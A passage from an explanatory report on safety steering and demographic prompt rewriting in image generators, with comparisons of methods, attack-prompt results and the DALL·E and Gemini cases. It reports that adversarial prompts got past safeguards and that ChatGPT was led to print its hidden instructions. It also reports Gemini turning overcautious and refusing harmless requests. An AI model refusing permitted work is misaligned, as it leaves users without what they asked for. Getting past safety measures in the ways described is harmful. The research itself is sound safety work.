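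The country results also differ from the example in that steering reduced Japan's rate proportionally more than the average, which narrowed the gap. The threshold may explain this, because it allows more correction when a prompt leads strongly towards the unsafe concept. The example shows how a skewed word can keep a higher rate than other words under the same steering, but it probably overstates the gap.

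### Steering the text embedding

Several newer methods leave the noise estimates alone and change the text embedding, the numbers that the text encoder produces from the prompt.

Zhang, He and Chen (2024), in *SteerDiff*, trained a small classifier to find unsafe words and phrases in a prompt. They also trained a matrix $W$ to move the embedding $e$ of an unsafe phrase towards that of a safe counterpart, such as "saved" for "killed". GPT-4 supplied the counterparts. For each unsafe phrase, the image model receives a mixture of the moved and original embeddings, $\varepsilon W e + (1-\varepsilon)e$.

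SteerDiff acts only if it finds an unsafe phrase. "Japanese body" doesn't contain one, so the classifier would probably let the prompt through and the image model would draw its default. A method that looks for unsafe wording is badly suited to correcting skew, which shows up mostly in prompts with ordinary wording.

The method that Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, propose doesn't need to find an unsafe phrase. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few learned features, on the internal numbers of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. It has 3,072 features and uses 32 at a time. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable idea. To steer, the software passes a description of the unwanted concept, $x_C$, through the autoencoder and adds a multiple of the result to the embedding $x$ of the user's prompt:

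$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + W_{\text{dec}}\big(\lambda\,\text{Enc}(x_C)\big)$$

Enc picks out the active features and $W_{\text{dec}}$ turns them back into an embedding. A negative $\lambda$ pushes the prompt away from the concept. (This $\lambda$ is a strength, unlike the threshold in Safe Latent Diffusion.)

Kim and Ghadiyaram compared their method with others on I2P and on four sets of adversarial prompts, which people or programs designed to get past safeguards. The table shows how often each method still produced nudity. The last column shows how well pictures of everyday scenes match their captions.

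| Method | I2P | Average of four adversarial sets | Match with everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.8% | 87.1% | 31.3 |
| Negative prompt | 0.7% | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 4.0% | 64.4% | 29.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 2.3% | 47.3% | 29.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 1.7% | 32.4% | 28.4 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.4% | 4.3% | 30.8 |

The I2P result is less impressive than it looks, because Kim and Ghadiyaram trained the autoencoder on the same I2P prompts. Three of the four adversarial sets partly share this weakness, because their nudity prompts were adapted from I2P. The fourth, MMA-Diffusion, is better evidence because it draws on a different source. On its prompts, Concept Steerers cut the nudity rate from 95.7% to 6.0%, while the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion left it at 52.1%. On Ring-A-Bell, one of the other three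 sets, the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion did not reduce nudity, producing it for 90.7% of the prompts, compared with 88.1% without steering.

Negative prompts worked better than Safe Latent Diffusion in this comparison but worse than its stronger settings in the original one. The two studies measured different things. In the original study, Schramowski and colleagues counted many kinds of inappropriate content and used one description for all of them. A description that concentrates on nudity may steer images away from nudity more strongly than one that also lists theft and vandalism.

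Concept Steerers succeeded, whereas Friedrich and colleagues removed an average "unsafe" component from their text encoder's output without reducing unsafe pictures. Three differences between the studies may explain why their results differ. Removing a component only brings it to zero, while Concept Steerers can push it well past zero in the opposite direction. The studies also used different encoders, and Kim and Ghadiyaram targeted only nudity, which may be much easier to isolate than nine kinds of unsafe content at once.

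### Steering with an outside classifier

Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompts rely on what the generator has learned about the unsafe concept. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a separate program to judge the picture as it forms:

1. The software uses the half-finished picture to estimate what the finished one will look like.
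2. A safety function $g$ scores this estimate. For nudity, the score falls as NudeNet becomes more confident that it has found exposed body parts. For violence, it falls as the picture becomes more similar, according to CLIP, to a text about violence.
3. The software calculates how a small change in each number of the text embedding $c$ would affect the score, and shifts the embedding in the direction that raises it:

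$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\bar x_0)$$

4. It uses the new embedding for the next generation step.

Here $\bar x_0$ is the estimate of the finished picture and $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction. A threshold lets the software skip the correction if the picture already looks safe enough.

Na and colleagues also tried applying the correction directly to the noisy picture. For everyday captions, this raised the Fréchet Inception Distance from 23.2 to 26.9, while correcting the text embedding lowered it slightly, to 22.0. They argue that working through the embedding keeps the result closer to what the model would naturally generate. A direct correction can push the picture towards anything the classifier scores well, even if it looks unnatural.

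On 95 Ring-A-Bell prompts for nudity, the share of safe pictures was 8% without steering, 76% with Safe Latent Diffusion and between 79% and 92% with the new method, depending on its settings. The new method's pictures also stayed closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90 (1 means identical), compared with 0.65 for Safe Latent Diffusion.

These nudity figures favour the new method, because NudeNet both steers the generator and evaluates the pictures. Steering could produce nudity that NudeNet fails to detect, and those pictures would count as successes. The violence results are more convincing, because CLIP steers the generator and GPT-4o evaluates the pictures. They also cover more recent generators. The table gives the results for the strongest steering that Na and colleagues tested on each generator.

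| Model | Safe pictures without steering | Safe pictures with steering | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 11% | 70% | 0.60 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 12% | 68% | 0.57 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 4% | 77% | 0.80 |

Between a quarter and a third of the violent prompts still succeeded, even though the pictures from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 had changed considerably. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method also needed 45.4 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 8.2, because the software has to trace the score back through the generator. Using less precise numbers cut this to 22.8 gigabytes with almost no loss of safety. A batch of four pictures took 15.8 seconds without steering, 22.7 seconds with Safe Latent Diffusion, and between 14 and 51 seconds with the new method.

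### Editing only the unsafe region

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes only the part of a picture that looks unsafe. The software first compares the prompt's embedding with the closest of many stored harmful and harmless prompts, and a small classifier turns the comparison into a safety score. If the score is too low, the software makes a provisional picture without showing it to the user. It then adds noise to one patch at a time and measures how much this reduces the picture's similarity to the harmful prompts. The software treats the patches where noise reduces the similarity most as unsafe and blurs them.

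The user always receives a picture instead of a refusal, so an attacker learns less about where the limit lies. The paper describes its method inconsistently. Its formulas describe blurring a provisional picture, which is strictly speaking editing rather than steering, but its discussion of examples describes newly composed scenes with clothed figures.

In tests on four sets of sexual prompts, Disciplined Diffusion removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the exposed body parts that NudeNet found in the original pictures. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion removed 71.1%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on partly filtered data, produced 47.5% fewer than the original model.

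The same paper also reports weaker results. In an experiment on the contribution of each component, the full system scored 92.8% on a set of prompts for which the main comparison reports 99.5%. When Stable Diffusion's safety checker was used instead of NudeNet, it flagged pictures from between 14% and 24% of the adversarial prompts as harmful. The checker is known for false alarms, so the true share may be lower. But results that are near-perfect with one detector and much worse with another are weak support for a claim of near-complete removal.

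### Content-rating tags

A developer can also prepare a model for steering by adding a content rating to every training caption. A picture of a dancer in a leotard might have the caption "dancer, rating: safe", while a sexualised one has "dancer, rating: explicit". Software can then add the safe tag to every prompt or use the explicit tag as a negative prompt. LAION's p_unsafe scores would make such tags easy to produce for its images.

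The tags distinguish safe pictures from sexualised ones that have the same alt-text. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 training pictures captioned "dancer" are sexualised. Suppose the program that assigns the ratings catches 270 of them and wrongly marks the other 30 as safe. The prompt "dancer, rating: safe" then corresponds to 730 pictures (700 safe ones and those 30), of which about 4% are sexualised. If the rate among all training pictures is 5%, the pictures tagged safe are safer than average, so guidance lowers the rate further. The idealised formula for guidance gives a rate of under 3% in the output, even without safety guidance, compared with 97% for "dancer" alone.

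There is evidence for this idea in language models. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of making a language model's text less toxic. Two come from earlier work by Prabhumoye and colleagues. One adds a numerical toxicity score to each training text, and the other adds a sentence that calls the text toxic or non-toxic. When the model is used, the prompt asks for a score of zero in the first method and a non-toxic text in the second.

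On Toxigen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the average toxicity score fell from 41.4 for an ordinary model to 22.0 with the numerical tags and 19.0 with the sentences. On Real Toxicity Prompts, it fell only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 with the tags and 30.1 with the sentences.

A rating tag is only a default for people who use the official software. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can choose the tag, so they can request explicit pictures simply by typing the explicit one. This matters little for a hosted service that controls the final prompt.

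### Does steering need the unsafe images?

Rating tags can work only if the training set contains both kinds of picture. Schramowski and colleagues similarly argue that safety guidance can move a model away from an unsafe concept only if the model has learned what the concept looks like, so they advise against removing all such content from the training data. If they are right, filtering could make steering less effective.

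The researchers didn't train models on different data to test how it affects steering, but they did apply safety guidance to Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual images out of the training data. At the maximum setting, guidance reduced the share of inappropriate images generated from sexual prompts from 29% to 5%. In the unfiltered version 1.4, the share fell from 35% to 6%. Both reductions are about 83%, so filtering doesn't appear to have made steering weaker for these prompts.

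For the country prompts, steering cut the share of nude pictures by about three-quarters in version 1.4 but only by half in version 2.0, from 12% to 6%. Steering may have become weaker, but there was also less nudity left to remove. The final rate was lower with both measures than with either one alone.

The comparison also suggests that the filter helped most with ambiguous prompts. Without steering, nudity from the country prompts fell by about two thirds between versions 1.4 and 2.0, while inappropriate material from the I2P prompts for sexual content fell by only a sixth. This fits the idea that filtering changes a model's defaults more easily than it stops deliberate requests. But the filter may not explain the whole difference, because version 2.0 also had a new text encoder and Q16's false alarms affect only the I2P figures.

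Version 2.0 can't show what would happen after complete filtering. Some sexual images got past the filter, and the developers hadn't filtered the data used to train the model's text encoder. The model could still have learned enough about nudity to steer away from it.

Methods that use a separate classifier depend less on what the generator has learned. NudeNet can recognise nudity because its developers trained it on nude pictures, regardless of what the generator was trained on. A company can therefore keep unsafe images for training its classifiers and leave them out of the generator's training set. The generator must still be able to produce a safe alternative, but that requires only ordinary pictures.

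### Toxic training text and steerable language models

The best controlled evidence that unsafe training data can help steering comes from language models. Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Every version received the same amount of clean web text, but the researchers varied the proportion of added 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the total. They treated these posts as almost entirely toxic, and trained two models for each proportion.

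The researchers steered each model by changing its internal values while it generated text. A simple classifier identified the directions in which toxic and harmless texts differed, and the software shifted the 30 most useful parts of the model away from toxicity. The last column of the table shows how well the model predicts ordinary text; lower values are better.

| Training text | Steering | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Prediction error |
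|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the clean model, but weak steering made it less toxic than the clean model on both tests, with almost the same increase in prediction error. Steered toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text was toxic. It rose at higher percentages but stayed below the clean model's.

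Li and colleagues explain that a model needs enough examples of a concept to represent it separately from others. If toxic text is rare, its representation may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, and steering then damages both. In a small artificial experiment, they gave a network more patterns than it had room to store separately. The more often a rare pattern appeared in the training data, the less its representation overlapped with the others.

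The advantage is less clear with stronger steering. The clean model with strong steering and the 10% model with medium steering have nearly the same prediction error, 2.88 and 2.85. Of the two, the 10% model is much better on Toxigen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts.

The researchers also attacked the models with 200 automatically optimised prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the one trained on toxic text. With so few prompts, this difference could be due to chance. Without steering, over 80% succeeded against either model. A user who removes the steering from an open-weight release is left with the unsteered model.

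### What carries over to images

Li and colleagues argue that developers should judge training data and later safeguards together, and this applies to image generators too. A developer who tests a filter only on the unsteered model could reject data that would have given the best final product, or keep data that makes it worse.

The 10% figure doesn't apply to image generators, because it comes from small language models, and the researchers say that developers should find the right amount by experiment. In PRX, the unsafe output rate had risen by about half of its maximum at a contamination rate of only 1.2%. If image models learn to recognise an unsafe concept as quickly as they learn to draw it, LAION's 3% is already more than enough for steering, and adding unsafe images would only increase the output that steering has to remove.

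A language model learns about toxicity from the same text it learns to write from. In an image generator, filtering the training images doesn't erase what the text encoder learned about the word "nudity", so methods that steer the text embedding may keep working. But methods like safety guidance work only if the image model also connects the word with something visible.

How much filtering weakens steering depends on the kind of content. If Friedrich and colleagues are right that a model must be trained on images of naked bodies to draw them well, thorough filtering would remove both nudity and the ability to steer away from it. That would do little harm, since there would be little nudity left to steer away from. Violence and humiliation are harder to filter out because a model can assemble them from harmless parts. Filtering could then weaken the model's representation of "violence" as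 a concept while leaving it able to draw a stabbing, so steering would be weaker where the developer still needs it.

None of these steering trials compares image models that differ only in their training data. A researcher could make that comparison by applying the same safety guidance to the PRX models trained with 0%, 1.2% and 9.6% unsafe images and measuring the results for nudity and violence separately. If steering removed a smaller share of the violent pictures from the filtered model, the experiment would support Schramowski and colleagues' advice for violent content.

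## Prompt rewriting in deployed products

Steering corrects an image while the model generates it. Many companies also change the user's prompt before the image model receives it. If a request for a doctor doesn't mention gender or ancestry, the software may add "female" or "South Asian", usually without notifying the user. This takes few resources and no new training, but it doesn't change the model's default, which returns whenever the software misses a prompt or the company drops the rule.

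### OpenAI's change to DALL·E 2

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL·E 2's pictures of people reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied to prompts, such as "firefighter", that described a person without specifying race or gender. The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked, but some customers noticed its effects. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a forum user whose storyboard characters changed ethnicity from one picture to the next.

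In OpenAI's internal evaluation, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. OpenAI didn't publish the two rates behind this ratio. If the ratio compares percentages, the earlier one can't have been above 8.3%, because twelve times that is 100%. The share could have risen from 8% to 96%, or from 1% to 12%.

The figure also measures what users perceived, while the stated aim was accuracy. To test accuracy, OpenAI would have had to count the people from each group in the pictures and compare their shares with those in the world's population. A user may well call a group of six firefighters diverse if one of them is Asian, but about 60% of the world's people live in Asia.

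### A language model writes the prompt

For DALL·E 3, released in October 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT, do the rewriting. GPT-4 turned vague requests into detailed prompts, mainly to get more interesting pictures. Because the early trial had produced mostly young white women, OpenAI also tuned GPT-4's instructions to make it describe people more diversely when the user hadn't described them.

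OpenAI scored how well the rewritten prompts followed its guidelines. These scores don't measure the images, and they are meaningful only relative to each other. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Sending the tuned version's prompts through a second language model raised the score to between 75.3 and 77.1, but OpenAI launched without this step, partly because it would have made users wait longer. Early versions also sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

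Conitzer and Leben describe the instructions that Leben got ChatGPT to print in December 2023. One rule required ChatGPT to state each person's descent and gender directly, and to use all descents with "EQUAL probability". It also banned the words "various" and "diverse", presumably because a vague word leaves the choice to the image model's default.

A chatbot can invent such a text, but this one has some independent support. Popular AI reports that in January 2024 a developer asked DALL·E 3 for an image of a child called Kate making pizza with friends. The rewritten prompt described the children as Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern, five of the six descents listed as examples in the printed rule. The sixth is "White", which overlaps with "Caucasian". If the model chose evenly from that list, a third of the people would be white and none would be East Asian.

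A month after Leben's test, Conitzer found that the rule was gone, with obvious effects on pictures of scientists and basketball players. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares DALL·E 3 with its successor, 4o image generation, on prompts such as "a doctor" and "a happy person".

| Prompts for one person | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
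| Black | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Prompts that produced both men and women in 20 attempts | 35% | 46% |

DALL·E 3's 90% is what we would expect if prompt rewriting had hidden a strong default that returned without it. This is an inference, because OpenAI doesn't say which instructions were in force during the test. The newer model's output is more diverse by OpenAI's measures, but its share of East Asian people fell to 2%, while about a fifth of the world's population lives in East Asia. More diverse output can therefore match the world's population less closely in some respects.

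### Gemini in February 2024

Google's attempt to diversify its image generator's output failed publicly within three weeks of launch. The company added the generator, based on its Imagen 2 model, to the Gemini app at the start of February 2024. Users shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, as Gizmodo (2024) reported, and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) also mentions female popes.

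Google stopped Gemini from drawing people and published an explanation on 23 February. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote as the senior vice president responsible. He said Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone anywhere in the world who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. He gave two reasons for the failure:

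- The tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, such as those about particular historical groups.
- Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended. It took harmless prompts for sensitive ones and refused them.

Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group, and said a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. Such requests may have been among the harmless prompts that the model misread. He didn't explain why the model had become more cautious. He also didn't say whether "tuning" meant adding words to the prompt, fine-tuning or both, so his account doesn't confirm the common description of Gemini as a case of prompt rewriting.

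Google first turned off the generation of pictures of people. Raghavan promised significant improvements and extensive testing before Google turned it back on, but he did not promise a specific technical fix.

### Why a blanket rule errs in both directions

A simple calculation shows why a rule that ignores context does badly when the model's default is strong. Suppose that the software adds "female" to a fixed share $q$ of all prompts about people, and that the model always obeys. If women make up a share $p$ of the default output, the new share is

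$$p' = q + (1-q)\,p$$

Suppose also that the model draws women in 5% of its pictures of surgeons and 40% of its pictures of lecturers (all the figures are invented). To get an even split, the developer has to add "female" to 47% of prompts for surgeons but only 17% of prompts for lecturers. The table shows what happens when the developer uses either rate for every profession.

| Prompt | Women by default | "Female" added to 47% | "Female" added to 17% |
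|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 5% | 50% | 21% |
| Lecturer | 40% | 68% | 50% |
| Nurse | 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Pope | 0% | 47% | 17% |

The stronger setting corrects the gender imbalance in pictures of surgeons but makes almost half of the popes women. The weaker setting leaves four in five surgeons male and still makes one in six popes female. If the software instead chose "male" or "female" at random for every prompt, with equal odds, it would also correct the imbalance among nurses, but half of the popes would be women.

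The stronger the model's default, the more forceful the rewriting rule has to be. If the training data were balanced enough for 40% of the surgeons to be women, the gentler setting would be enough, and there would be fewer inaccurate images of popes. Safety guidance has a similar problem, because guidance strong enough to work on the most skewed words also affects every other prompt.

### Measuring both kinds of error

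*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such additions reduce accuracy. Its test set, DoFaiR, has 756 entries, each about a group of people who took part in a historical event. GPT-4o used Wikipedia to label which races or genders were involved. Two people checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

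The researchers asked DALL·E 3 for pictures of these groups, with and without a phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". They then used FairFace to assign each face to one of seven racial groups. The middle column of the table shows how often the pictures correctly included or left out a racial group. The last column is converted from the researchers' measure of excess diversity.

| Prompt to DALL·E 3 | Groups correctly present or absent | Racial groups too many per picture |
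|---|---|---|
| No addition | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity phrase | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| Diversity phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

The diversity phrase lowered accuracy by 8 points. When a language model first looked up who had taken part and added this to the prompt, accuracy rose above its original level. The excess of 1.3 groups without any addition is partly an artefact, because FairFace often gets race wrong. OpenAI's own rewriting may also have contributed, as it seems to have applied to developers' requests at the time. (The gender results are less reliable. For one diversity phrase, the published figures for DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion are identical on all four measures, which looks like a copying error.)

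DoFaiR covers only history, so a model that drew every modern surgeon as a man would lose nothing on it. DivBench, the test that Friedrich and colleagues introduce in *Beyond Overcorrection*, includes both kinds of prompt. Twenty of its 60 prompts leave everything open, such as "farmer" and "CEO". Another 20 fix the gender, such as "pope" and "actress", and 20 fix the race, such as "samurai" and "Maasai person". Each model draws 100 pictures per prompt, and the vision-language model LLaVA sorts the people into two genders and four racial groups. Two scores follow:

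$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct groups shown}}{\text{all groups shown}}\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct groups shown}}{\text{all groups that fit the prompt}}$$

If a model draws only Western men for "farmer", both groups it shows ("male" and "Western") fit the prompt, so its precision is 100%. But six groups fit the prompt, so its recall is only 33%. If it draws men and women for "pope", its precision for gender is 50% and its recall is 100%. Low precision therefore means the model shows diversity where the prompt rules it out, and low recall means it shows too little where the prompt allows it.

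Friedrich and colleagues tested nine models. Eight of them (DALL·E 3, Imagen 3, two FLUX models and four versions of Stable Diffusion) had high precision and low recall, meaning they seldom drew a wrong group but mostly kept to narrow stereotypes. Imagen 3 is the successor to the model behind the Gemini scandal, and it erred in the opposite direction by showing too little diversity, at least without whatever Gemini adds. The ninth model, Adobe's Firefly, had the highest recall but more often added diversity where it didn't belong.

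The team then tried three corrections on Stable Diffusion 3.5:

1. Random steering pushed each picture towards "male" or "female" with equal probability, and did the same for race, whatever the prompt.
2. Context-aware steering first had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about what gender and descent the person in the prompt would have. It repeated this several times and took the majority answer, then steered only the attributes that were open.
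3. Context-aware rewriting used the same answers but wrote the attributes into the prompt.

Context-aware rewriting had the highest precision and recall, ahead of Firefly and unmodified Stable Diffusion 3.5. Context-aware steering came second on precision and third on recall, where Firefly was second. Random steering had lower precision than either context-aware method because it also changed images of popes and samurai.

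Firefly had the best combined score of the nine unmodified models, but this ranking depends on the mix of prompts. The combined score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On a set of 20 prompts that leave gender open and 20 that fix it, a model that always draws both genders averages 75% precision and 100% recall. A model that always draws one suitable gender averages 100% precision and 75% recall, so both have a combined score of 86%. A company whose customers mostly ask for office workers would prefer the first model, while a publisher of history books would prefer the second.

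DivBench is also small, and some of its labels are debatable. For example, it lists "Olympic medal winner" among the prompts with a fixed race. Its scores, as defined, count which groups appear but not how often, so 99 male farmers and one female farmer could earn full marks for gender. Even so, Wan and colleagues found the same advantage for checking the context, using different prompts and a different model. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this finding. 4o's pictures were more varied than DALL·E 3's on open prompts, yet on prompts with a fixed answer, such as "the founding fathers", they matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

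### Skew from the language model

A language model that interprets prompts also has its own associations. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four image generators that use such a model, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, with four that use simpler text encoders. They gave each generator 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations and scored how far the pictures departed from an even split by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. As a group, the generators with language models produced more skewed pictures at every level of prompt detail.

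Those eight models differ in many other ways, including their training data, so a test within the same models is better evidence. Their developers supply a system prompt, a fixed instruction on how the language model should interpret the user's request. When Park and colleagues removed it, the numbers passed to the image model had weaker associations with gender. They also turned these numbers back into text and found that the text agreed with the pictures on demographic attributes 64% of the time. This is weak support for a causal link, because if most of the texts describe men and most of the pictures show men, they will often agree by chance.

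Naming one attribute in a prompt can make the others more uniform. The prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair, though it didn't specify race or hair color. A rewriting rule that adds only gender could therefore reduce one imbalance and increase another.

Park and colleagues propose that the language model write a new system prompt for each request. It first lists the stereotypes the request might trigger, then writes instructions to vary only what the user left open. The method reduced the skew at every level of detail, and pictures matched their prompts almost as well as before. It took 5% more computation for Qwen-Image and 23% more for SANA 1.5, a smaller model.

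### Which default is right

Context can't settle what a doctor looks like, as it can for a pope. Conitzer and Leben illustrate the choice with Black doctors in the United States, where about 14% of the population and 6% of doctors are Black. Out of 100 pictures of doctors, 20 would show a Black doctor under an even split among the five racial groups of the US census, 14 if the pictures matched the population, 6 if they matched the profession, and perhaps fewer than 6 without any correction.

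A company that leaves a commercial model's output uncorrected is still choosing a default, because earlier decisions have already shaped that output. OpenAI's filter for DALL·E 2 removed more images of women than of men, and preference training can shift the balance again. Conitzer and Leben note the argument for leaving the output alone, which is that a company shouldn't use instructions to hide the state of its data.

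Matching images to reality requires choosing which population to match. The profession's 6% describes doctors as they are, but it also carries past exclusion into new pictures, which is the main argument for using the whole population's 14%. Conitzer and Leben consider these two figures the best candidates. Neither suits a user in Nairobi or Osaka, and OpenAI says it eventually aims for a default that better matches each user's location. That could help with the prompt "a doctor", but it would produce unsuitable pictures for a user in Japan who is illustrating an article about Brazil.

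An even split requires no statistics and makes small groups visible, and some defend it as compensation for historical unfairness. But the result depends on the list of groups. With five groups, one that makes up 1% of a country could appear in 20% of the pictures. Dividing one of the five into two would raise its members' share from 20% to 33%. Researchers often use an even split as the standard. In the study by Park and colleagues, a generator that matched the 6% exactly would count as biased, so a claim that a product is "less biased" may already assume that an even split is the right target.

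Hardly anyone disputes that a user's stated wishes should come first. Raghavan says so, and OpenAI's policy for 4o is to follow specified attributes even if the picture becomes historically false. It is harder to decide what to show when the user doesn't specify. The developer who asked for Kate and her friends wanted the children's ethnicity left unspecified, but a photorealistic picture has to give them a particular appearance. If the software always picks the most common group, everyone else has to ask specifically to see people like themselves, but if it picks at random, users with a particular setting in mind have to correct it.

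Complaints may push companies towards doing too little about skewed outputs, because overcorrection is easier to notice. A single picture of a Black Wehrmacht soldier is visibly wrong and anyone can share it, but users would have to see many pictures of surgeons to notice that women are missing, and most users make only a few.

### What products document in 2026

Rewriting is still routine, but the documentation says little about demographics. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers, the chat model automatically revises the prompt "for improved performance" and returns the new text in a field called revised_prompt. Developers can check that field to see whether the model has added a gender or an ethnicity, but the guide doesn't mention a rule about either. They can also send a prompt directly to OpenAI's image models. xAI offers a similar choice. The language model writes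 the prompt in xAI's image tool, but developers who already have an exact prompt can send it directly.

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* is more explicit about the older system. It says the goal of rewriting was "more diverse and higher-quality images" and that customers of Microsoft's cloud service could not turn it off for DALL·E 3. Microsoft retired that model on 4 March 2026.

Automatic rewriting can worsen results even when demographics are not involved. Popular AI cites an experiment in which 1,891 participants tried to reproduce target images. Automatically revising their prompts removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2 on this task.

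Prompt rewriting can also make pictures safer. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a thinking mode that the company trained to turn harmful requests into harmless ones. On prompts designed to break the company's rules, 6.7% of the pictures made in this mode broke them before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. After blocking, the rates were almost equal, at 0.8% and 0.9%.

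Neither this card nor OpenAI's September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports the gender or race of the people its model draws by default. The company's March 2025 evaluation of 4o did, and it included a plan to reduce the remaining skew by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training.
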